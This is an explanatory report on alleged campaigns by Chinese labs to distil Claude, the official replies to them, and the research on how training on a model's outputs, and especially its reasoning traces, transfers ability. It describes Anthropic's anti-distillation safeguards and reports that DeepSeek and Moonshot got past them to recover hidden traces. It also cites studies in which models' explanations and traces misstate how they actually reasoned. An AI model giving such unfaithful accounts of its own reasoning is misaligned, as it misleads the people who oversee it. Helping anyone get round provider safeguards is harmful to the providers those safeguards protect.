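The training purpose is clearer in Xiaomi's case. Xiaomi saved sessions that customers had with its own MiMo models and later ran them through Claude. As far as Anthropic could tell, the customers never received Claude's answers, so Xiaomi cannot have done this to improve the service.

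The purpose of MiniMax's reselling service is less certain. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the customers' exchanges for training, because the service runs through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax and offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. The inference is plausible, because other resellers save their customers' exchanges and sell them to laboratories. But MiniMax could also be reselling Claude in China to make money, and a company hiding its ownership would have a good reason not to offer its own models. Anthropic reports no sign that MiniMax saved or trained on these exchanges.

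Anthropic does not say when the shell company was created. If it was already operating during the first campaign, some of the traffic from MiniMax's infrastructure in the February figures may have come from paying customers with projects of their own.

### Replies from Beijing and from the companies

Chinese officials have rejected the American accusations. In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called a White House memo about "industrial-scale" distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, after a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian objected to politicizing technology and trade, according to 北京青年报's *白宫官员指责月之暗面复制Anthropic模型 外交部回应* (2026). In the quoted reply, Lin did not say whether Moonshot had copied the model.

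China responded more fully to the joint advisory. Embassy spokesperson Liu Chang told a Russian state news agency that the accusations were unfounded and politically motivated, according to Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026). On 9 September, the Commerce Ministry called them groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

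"Groundless" could mean that the companies did not collect the data or that they did nothing wrong by collecting it. In most of its statement, the ministry argues that they did nothing wrong. Its comparison with American companies is incomplete, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their models for others to use, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude. The ministry made its statement a day before Anthropic published its account of the relayed requests, so it was not responding to that charge.

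The companies have said almost nothing. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. Neither article includes a reply from MiniMax.

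China's internet regulator opened an inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot over customer data they may have relayed to Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff, worried that military, police and corporate data had been exposed to the United States, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026). *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator first summoned all seven laboratories Anthropic named, but soon concentrated on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The regulator did not focus on Alibaba, whose campaign was much larger, which suggests that it was concerned about Chinese data leaving the country rather than the use of Claude for training.

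The investigation does not itself establish wrongdoing, and as of 22 September the regulator had not decided on any penalty. But its officials can demand records that Anthropic has never seen. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's servers should show which customers' requests went to Claude and which answers the companies kept.

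## How training on a model's answers passes on its abilities

"Distillation" refers to two procedures. In the original one, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible output. In the second, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, which is usually all that a commercial API such as Anthropic's returns. Enough examples of that text can convey much the same information as the probabilities, though less efficiently.

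### Full probabilities and sampled text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described the original procedure. An image-recognition model assigns a probability to every possible label, and even the tiny probabilities are informative. Given a picture of a BMW, the model may assign "garbage truck" a very small probability that is still many times larger than the probability of "carrot". A student model trained to match all these probabilities learns which things look alike as well as what each is called.

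"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports experiments in which a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits with help from a large one. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. The smaller one made 146 with ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another run, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. After a correction to one setting that had made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probability the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

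A language model does the same with tokens, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it writes one. To match a teacher's probabilities, a developer needs the full list at every position and a student that splits text into the same tokens. Neither is usually available for the strongest models, according to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026). Lambert therefore argues in Interconnects that "synthetic data" would be a better name for most of what people now call distillation.

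### Why samples can stand in for probabilities

In supervised fine-tuning, the student reads a prompt and the teacher's answer. At each position, the training program looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. For an answer of n tokens, the loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

where p(y₁) is the student's probability for the first token, p(y₂) its probability for the second after reading the first, and so on. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. Training adjusts the student to make the total smaller. Only the answer's tokens count, as *SODA* (2026) specifies, because the student has to learn to answer the prompt, not to write it.

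Now take a single position, and let q(a) be the teacher's probability for token a. The teacher writes a with probability q(a), and the loss is then −log p(a). Averaged over many samples, the loss is

−Σ q(a) log p(a) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) + Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)]

The term −Σ q(a) log q(a) is the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its next token is. The other term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so it can lower the average loss only by reducing the divergence. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) starts from the same equation.

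Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens. The entropy of this distribution is 0.802. Four possible students would score as follows.

| Student's probabilities | Average loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.396 | 0.594 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.297 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.986 | 0.184 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 | 0 |

The student in the top row gives its highest probability to the same token as the teacher. It still does worse than a student that gives every token equal probability, because it gives almost none to two tokens that the teacher writes 30% of the time.

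The student has no access to the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose its own are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the teacher produces the first token. The training step then changes the student's internal scores for the three tokens in proportion to +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, which is the actual outcome (1, 0, 0) minus the student's probabilities. If the teacher had produced the third token, the changes would have been −0.4, −0.4 and +0.8. Averaged over the teacher's choices, the changes are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. This equals the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, so training on the teacher's probabilities directly would have produced the same change in one step. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, puts this more formally, describing sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution.

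Samples give only a noisy estimate of the probabilities. In ten samples, the first token might turn up five times or nine, but in a thousand, its share will nearly always fall between 67% and 73%. Real training is harder than this because a long answer almost never repeats word for word. The student usually sees one sample at each position and has to generalise from similar passages elsewhere.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the number of samples affects the gap between a student model's loss on the collected answers and its loss on new ones. Under standard assumptions, the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers, so a hundred times as many would cut it to about a tenth. The paper proposes a defence that makes the answers less independent. The provider would link the random choices behind its answers, so that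 different accounts asking similar questions received related replies. In the simplest version, a hundred accounts would yield no more distinct answers than one, while a customer with a single account would notice no difference.

### From prompts to a trained model

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. The teacher model was Alibaba's own QwQ-32B, but the steps would be much the same with Claude.

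Alibaba began with problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. It used another Qwen model to remove questions whose answers would be hard to check and those the model could already answer without written-out reasoning. It also used the model to label each question by subject so that no subject would dominate.

QwQ-32B then wrote several answers to each question, and when it kept failing a question, human annotators assessed the answers. Alibaba discarded answers with wrong results, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork or odd switches of language, and those whose reasoning contradicted their summary. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes much the same routine as standard practice and notes that some developers also select answers that suit the particular student model.

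When a laboratory filters out wrong answers, the student learns to match only the teacher's correct ones. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts. If the laboratory collects eight answers, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The student could therefore end up solving such problems more often than the teacher does. Students do sometimes overtake their teachers. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic.

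Alibaba fine-tuned its model on a small selection of the surviving answers, using few training steps, because it wanted to establish a basic pattern of reasoning and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used 3,995 new problems that were as hard as possible but still within the model's reach. Over 170 training steps, the largest Qwen3 model's score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

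The order matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will almost certainly contain only failures. If fine-tuning raises the rate to one in ten, the batch has an 81% chance of containing at least one success. According to CNAS, a model that has learned from a stronger model's solutions can likewise solve more of the problems in the next stage, so it learns from harder ones.

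Reinforcement learning still takes a lot of computing, most of which goes into generating the student model's own attempts. As Lambert points out, another model's text can't replace those attempts. Claude's answers could give MiniMax a better starting point, but MiniMax would still need the chips for reinforcement learning.

### Drawing out an ability and adding knowledge

A small fine-tuning set can be enough when the base model is already capable. Qwen3 was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens, presumably including many worked solutions. Such a model may be able to solve a problem but continue the text with another exercise instead. A few thousand examples can train it to usually give a careful solution. They can't do much, though, to supply facts missing from its pre-training. Examples of good medical answers may teach it to ask about a patient's other medicines, but not which medicines interact,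 beyond those the examples mention.

The line isn't sharp, and a few examples are more likely to be enough for teaching habits than for reaching top scores. Thinking Machines took a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that hadn't been trained for chat, and fine-tuned it on QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts. It reached 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, each further gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of data by the same factor. On that trend, reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many.

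The student's starting point matters too. The older Qwen2.5-7B reached only 55.5% after training on DeepSeek R1's answers to 800,000 prompts, twice as many. The two students had different teachers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a better base model can make up for having much less training data.

A better teacher model does not always produce a better student. Song and Zheng cite pre-training experiments in which improving the teacher at first helped a student of fixed size, trained on a fixed amount of data, and then made it worse. Giving the student more training data changed which teacher was best. Lambert also says that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse for no obvious reason. Thirteen million exchanges with Claude are therefore data to experiment with, and some of those experiments may have failed.

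### The 2023 imitation study and what changed

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence against learning from another company's model. The Berkeley team fine-tuned three fairly weak models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. The results looked excellent at first. In blind comparisons with ChatGPT, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal or better.

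The students did no better on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. They had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the model also used a list 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% afterward. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. The share of the model's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked about a reinforcement learning method, the best imitation laid out its answer like ChatGPT's but got it completely wrong.

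Narrower training worked better. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training, 15% after training on the general conversations, and 27% after training on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test. ChatGPT scored 31%. The 6,000 pairs can't have contained the answers to most of the test, so they probably taught the model to give facts it already had in the few words the scoring required. Gudibande and colleagues took a similar view of fine-tuning in general, and warned that training a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

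By 2025, developers had much better material for a student model to imitate. Many chat answers give a conclusion with little of the work behind it, while a reasoning model writes out the intermediate steps. Suppose the student can't multiply 17 by 24 in one go. It would learn little from the answer "408", but "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" consists of steps it can already manage, and the training loss covers every one of them. Developers can also discard wrong answers automatically in mathematics and code, whereas nobody can check tens of thousands of chat conversations for accuracy.

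Olmo 3's fine-tuning data was also more than 130 times the size of the largest set in the 2023 Berkeley study, and its base model was far stronger. Style can't explain a result like 60% on AIME, where only the final number counts. So the Berkeley study is a poor guide to what the three laboratories could have gained from Claude, although its point about base models has held up.

Its point about style has also held up. The training loss weights the choice between "Sure" and "Certainly" the same as the choice of which file to open. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* finds that a teacher's text mixes its decisions with its phrasing, and that part of a small student model's training goes to learning the phrasing.

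### Mistakes the teacher never made

Even a student model that copies its teacher closely can do badly on long tasks. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time.

This arithmetic applies to every model, including the teacher, and a good model copes by noticing and correcting its mistakes. A student trained only on the teacher's text has a harder time doing this, because it learned to continue answers the teacher had begun and now has to continue its own, mistakes included. If it deletes a configuration file that Claude would never have touched, none of its training examples show how to continue from there. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is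 the main weakness of off-policy data, meaning text that another model wrote.

Suppose the student still has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, but gets every step after that mistake wrong. It would average 0.53 mistakes in ten steps and about 37 in 100, so making the task ten times longer would multiply the mistakes by about 70. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would average 0.1 mistakes in ten steps and one in 100.

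Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in the worst case, an imitation learner's mistakes grow with the square of the number of steps. They propose letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and adding those answers to the training data. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the expert can recover from the learner's errors. They tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

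Written-out reasoning probably reduces the problem, since a teacher's reasoning often includes false starts and corrections. But the teacher is correcting its own mistakes, which may differ from the student's. Coding agents are more exposed to compounding errors than a model that answers a single question, because they take so many steps.

### Learning from the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies the same remedy to language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to produce the others. This method gives a score for every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer.

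In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The tokens where its reasoning goes wrong receive the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer receives no penalty because it follows predictably from the earlier tokens.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares this method with reinforcement learning. Both training runs started with the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on teachers' written answers, and used only mathematics and coding problems.

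| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not reported |
| …then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| …then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on all three tests with a tenth of the computing. Alibaba also argues that it widened the range of problems the model could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. But the test has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of one problem, the same as on AIME 2025.

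The table does not show what more off-policy data would have achieved. Thinking Machines tried to estimate this with its own model, which scored 60%. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts, while continued fine-tuning would have needed an estimated 2 million. Distillation used roughly one-ninth as much computing if the teacher's answers already existed, and one-thirtieth as much if someone had to generate them. Both comparisons depend on the 2 million figure, which is an extrapolation.

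The method also changes which imperfect students score well. Because the samples now come from the student, training reduces the KL divergence with teacher and student swapped. In the three-token example, the overconfident student now has a divergence of 0.277 and the even guesser 0.324, so the overconfident student now scores better. A student too small to copy everything the teacher does will tend to concentrate on one good approach instead of spreading its probability over all of them.

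Alibaba could do this because it owned the teacher models and could read their probabilities. A lab that reached Claude through resellers would have received only text.

### On-policy training with text alone

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train on the student's own attempts without those probabilities, called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The Microsoft team collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and trained a second model, the discriminator, to score them above the student's answers to the same prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to train the student to raise its scores. The discriminator kept training as the student improved, which made it harder to fool. When the team froze the discriminator instead, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of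 up to 1,300 tokens.

GAD beat ordinary fine-tuning in every reported test, but by small margins. With GPT-4o as judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.0 on everyday chat prompts before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD. Its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. Because the Qwen model started less than two points behind its teacher, this test had little room to show a transfer of ability.

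GAD did much worse on a harder test. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with GPT-5.2 as teacher. GAD raised the student's score on AIME 2024 only from 24.2% to 27.5%, while the team's own method raised it to 65.0%. In that method, the teacher compares four of its own answers to each problem with eight of the student's, writes a list of weighted criteria, and marks the student's answers against it. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to earn higher marks.

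To compare this with methods that need probabilities, they repeated the experiment with an open-weight Qwen teacher. The averages below cover four mathematics competitions.

| What the student learned from | Average score | Share of the gap to the teacher closed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.6% | 0% |
| The teacher's stored answers | 17.3% | 4% |
| The teacher's probabilities on the student's attempts | 32.8% | 42% |
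| The teacher's marks on the student's attempts | 45.9% | 74% |

The text-only method did clearly better. Hong and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this was because the teacher's probabilities were a bad guide to whether an answer was right. When one attempt was correct and another incorrect, the correct one got the higher mark about 90% of the time but the higher probability only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The teacher can assign a low probability to a correct solution in an unfamiliar style and a high one to a fluent wrong answer.

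With GPT-5.2 as teacher, a simpler method in which the teacher gives each attempt an overall score reached 61.6%, only about three points behind the method that uses criteria. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a strong model judge the student's own work, rather than from the criteria themselves. Gudibande and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a proprietary model might be useful for feedback as well as for answers to copy.

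The 4% for stored answers needs careful reading because Hong's team gave every method the same 17,000 problems, while Thinking Machines got its large gains from 400,000. Stored answers are easy to reuse, so a laboratory with millions of them would not stop at 17,000. The result shows that marks teach more per problem, which matters most to someone who can send only a limited number of requests.

If the teacher marks each attempt in one request, this method takes 13 requests per problem: four for answers, one for criteria and eight for marks. Hong's student model matched the probability method's best AIME 2024 score after 1,600 problems, or about 21,000 requests. All 17,000 problems would take about 221,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February would have been enough for a useful experiment of this kind, although nothing published shows that DeepSeek ran one.

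In newer methods, the teacher does more than grade the student's answers. In *EvoOPD* (November 2026), the teacher reads the student's attempts and writes diagnoses and corrections. The student also makes new attempts without help, and an automatic check marks each one right or wrong.

Such methods need the teacher throughout training, which *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) counts as a substantial cost. GAD avoids this cost by reusing stored answers. If the provider closes the accounts halfway through, a laboratory can still train on saved answers, but it can no longer have the teacher judge the student's new ones.

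## Written-out reasoning: what DeepSeek and later Moonshot asked for

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full traces of their newer models and show customers summaries. A laboratory that wants Claude's reasoning can use the summaries, try to recover the hidden traces, or ask Claude to explain finished answers. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek asked for explanations and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct the traces in a later phase of its campaign.

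### How a trace, a summary and an explanation differ

Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is a prime number. The three texts might look like this (the wording is invented).

| Text | Example |
|---|---|
| Trace | It's odd, so 2 is out. The digits add up to 13, so 3 is out, and so is 5. 7 × 55 = 385, no. 11 × 35 = 385, no. 13 × 30 = 390, no. 17 × 23 = 391, yes. Not prime. |
| Summary of the trace | Tested small primes in turn and found a factor. |
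| Explanation written afterwards | 391 is 400 − 9, or 20² − 3². That equals (20 − 3) × (20 + 3), or 17 × 23, so 391 is not prime. |

The trace is the best training material of the three because it contains the search. A student model trained on many traces like this one learns to try a prime, drop it when it fails and try the next, a method that works for any number. The failed attempts help too, because the student will also make failed attempts and need to recover from them.

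The summary names a method that worked, which is somewhat useful on a hard problem with many possible approaches, but it leaves out the steps. A student model trained only on summaries might learn to write that it had tested small primes without testing any.

The explanation is correct and more elegant than the trace, but it starts from an observation that is hard to make without already knowing the factors. For 371, the same trick requires noticing that 371 = 30² − 23², while testing primes in order finds 7 on the fourth try. Explanations like this teach a student how to present a solution, but much less about how to find one. This matters less when the answer is easy to find. For example, a clear explanation may be as good as a trace for teaching a student why a clause in a lease applies to a particular tenant.

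### Why an explanation may not match the reasoning

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to "imagine and articulate the internal reasoning behind a completed response". Claude would have had to imagine the reasoning even if it had written the response itself, because a new API request doesn't normally include the reasoning from an earlier one. Anthropic does not say whether the responses came from Claude, DeepSeek's own models or people.

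Models also give wrong accounts of work they have just done. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its answer described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that description from text written by people.

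A trace isn't a complete record of a model's reasoning either. Another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models on questions that included hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace showed this only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1.

The text can still be useful for training. A developer cares whether it leads the student model to right answers, and a student that learned to carry the 1 from Haiku's false account of how it adds would add correctly.

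*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of this kind directly. The researchers had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead there. Training on the successful attempts alone gave a score of 68.8%, and adding the after-the-fact reasoning raised it to 72.5%. On school mathematics problems, the same addition raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. That fits the idea that explanations help less when the difficulty lies in the search, although two tests with a small 2022 model can't settle it. The model was also learning from its own explanations, and Claude would write much better ones.

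DeepSeek already had R1, which writes long reasoning traces, but R1 learned to reason mostly on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A program cannot check in the same way whether a letter is persuasive or legal advice is sound. Claude's explanations could help with such tasks. A laboratory that has a good letter can ask Claude for the thinking that might lie behind it, then train a model to produce the thinking before the letter. The joint advisory of September 2026 includes "writing from drafted reasoning" among the uses it lists for DeepSeek. The phrase seems to describe the same technique, though the agencies do not explain it.

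### What students gain from traces

The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which describes about 800,000 training examples. Roughly 600,000 contained reasoning on mathematics, code, science and logic. DeepSeek made these by sampling several answers to each question from a version of R1 still in training and keeping the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the whole set, without reinforcement learning.

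DeepSeek also trained one of the same starting models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. This allows a comparison between learning from a teacher's traces and learning by trial and error.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
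| MATH-500 (competition mathematics, mostly easier) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than the other student on every test. On AIME, it closed 78% of the gap between that student and R1. On GPQA, which depends more on knowing science, it closed only 43%.

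The comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned student learned from R1, a far larger model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is a cheaper way to improve a small model, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The cheaper method is still attractive to a laboratory whose models trail Claude.

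A much smaller set can also have a large effect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to solve them. At the time, Gemini returned its reasoning along with its answers. They chose 1,000 of these examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it began to stop early.

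The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, just one more problem solved than with the chosen 1,000. Yet only about 54% of the chosen traces ended in the right answer. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, can't have been learning mathematical facts from the rest. It had already learned most of the mathematics it needed, so it was probably learning to write out steps, check them and start again when they fail.

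If a third of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges asked for reasoning, which is a guess, it collected about 50,000 explanations. That is fifty times as many examples as *s1* used and a sixteenth of what DeepSeek had made for its R1 students. Explanations may be less useful than traces, but 50,000 of them could still help, even though they would be less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported.

### Full traces against summaries

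In the strongest result from 2026, Anthropic trained one model on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised ones, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model trained on full traces solved 80.4% and the other solved 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an account of Anthropic's October post by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

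The 8.6 points alone don't show how much Claude's hidden reasoning mattered, because the two scores don't show how much either student improved from its starting point. The summaries alone would have provided nearly four-fifths of the gain if the student started at 40%, but less than a fifth if it started at 70%. Anthropic also had a reason to look for a large difference, since it was defending its decision to hide the traces.

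OpenAI found a difference in the same direction. For *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, it trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Students given exact reasoning traces did better than those given high-level summaries, and were still ahead after a small amount of reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

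Anthropic also reports that, in its own experiments, a student model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. This is plausible if the student mostly learns a way of working from a reasoning trace, as the *s1* results suggest. The finding also makes Anthropic's lists of targeted abilities a less reliable guide to what each laboratory could have gained.

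### What happens without any reasoning

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested what happens when a provider removes all reasoning from its answers. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and the student was the smaller and older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 on general topics. Jiang then made nine altered versions of the answers, each simulating a possible defence, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on each version.

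Of the nine changes, only removing the reasoning did much damage. Student models trained on complete answers scored 67.8% on MATH-500, while those trained on answers without reasoning scored 31.4%. But on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, models trained on complete answers solved 91.5% of the problems, and those trained without the reasoning did slightly better.

The difference arises because Jiang reduced a page of mathematical working to something like "42", but removed only the explanatory comments from programs, and a short program is already a set of worked steps. The result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding on SWE-bench. To fix a bug in a large project, a model has to decide which files to read, form a theory of what is wrong and rule out others, and the finished repair shows very little of that reasoning.

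In the mathematics experiment, Jiang had switched off the teacher's long reasoning mode, so the experiment removed ordinary worked solutions, not hidden traces. None of the ten training runs shows how well the student did before training, but Alibaba had reported 75.5% for it on the full MATH test, higher than the 67.8% it scored after learning from complete answers. The two tests may have been run differently, but perhaps the student had gained nothing in mathematics from its teacher. The fall to 31.4% would then mean that thousands of bare answers had trained it to stop working through problems. That is a good reason not to train on bare answers, but it is weak evidence of how much a student gains from reasoning.

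In another of Jiang's defences, a second model thoroughly reworded the teacher's answers. Students trained on the reworded answers scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly above students trained on the originals. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones barely changed the mathematics and programming scores but lowered a general conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. So students can learn from answers that are reworded or include a fair number of mistakes, as the *s1* students did, but they need the steps. A summary would therefore protect very little if it only reworded the steps, and more if it left them out.

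Hiding the steps may still protect less than these experiments suggest, because most of them stop after fine-tuning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a real laboratory would then train its model by reinforcement learning. When they added this stage, approximate reasoning based on what commercial APIs already return improved student models as much as full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to roughly reconstruct a trace.

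This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's result, in which exact traces kept their advantage. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and tested coding and security, so its students may not have had time to catch up, or those tasks may depend more on details that an approximation loses. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, full traces would mainly give DeepSeek or Moonshot a head start. Reinforcement learning could eventually make up the difference, but it takes a lot of computing power, and US export controls make advanced chips hard for Chinese laboratories to get.

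### Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot had later recovered hidden reasoning traces from Claude despite its safeguards. DeepSeek had earlier requested explanations, and the change suggests that it thought the traces were worth the extra trouble. Alibaba also sought the reasoning of two Opus models, in the largest campaign Anthropic has reported.

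Anthropic's oldest defence is to summarise Claude's reasoning. It has done this since the Claude 4 models, and OpenAI does the same, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Summaries are also convenient for customers, who seldom want to read thousands of words of trial and error. By February, Anthropic was also running classifiers, which are automatic filters that detect requests designed to draw out reasoning for training.

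*Preserved thinking* describes a restriction that Anthropic added in the late summer of 2026. Claude's API returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue its reasoning. The API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before that reasoning have changed. Anthropic introduced this check because distillers often alter the earlier turns of a conversation.

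On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the restriction applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees most of the abuse. On the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. Four of the six models also accept encrypted reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked one, so that a laboratory can't use a new account to continue saved conversations after Anthropic bans the old one.

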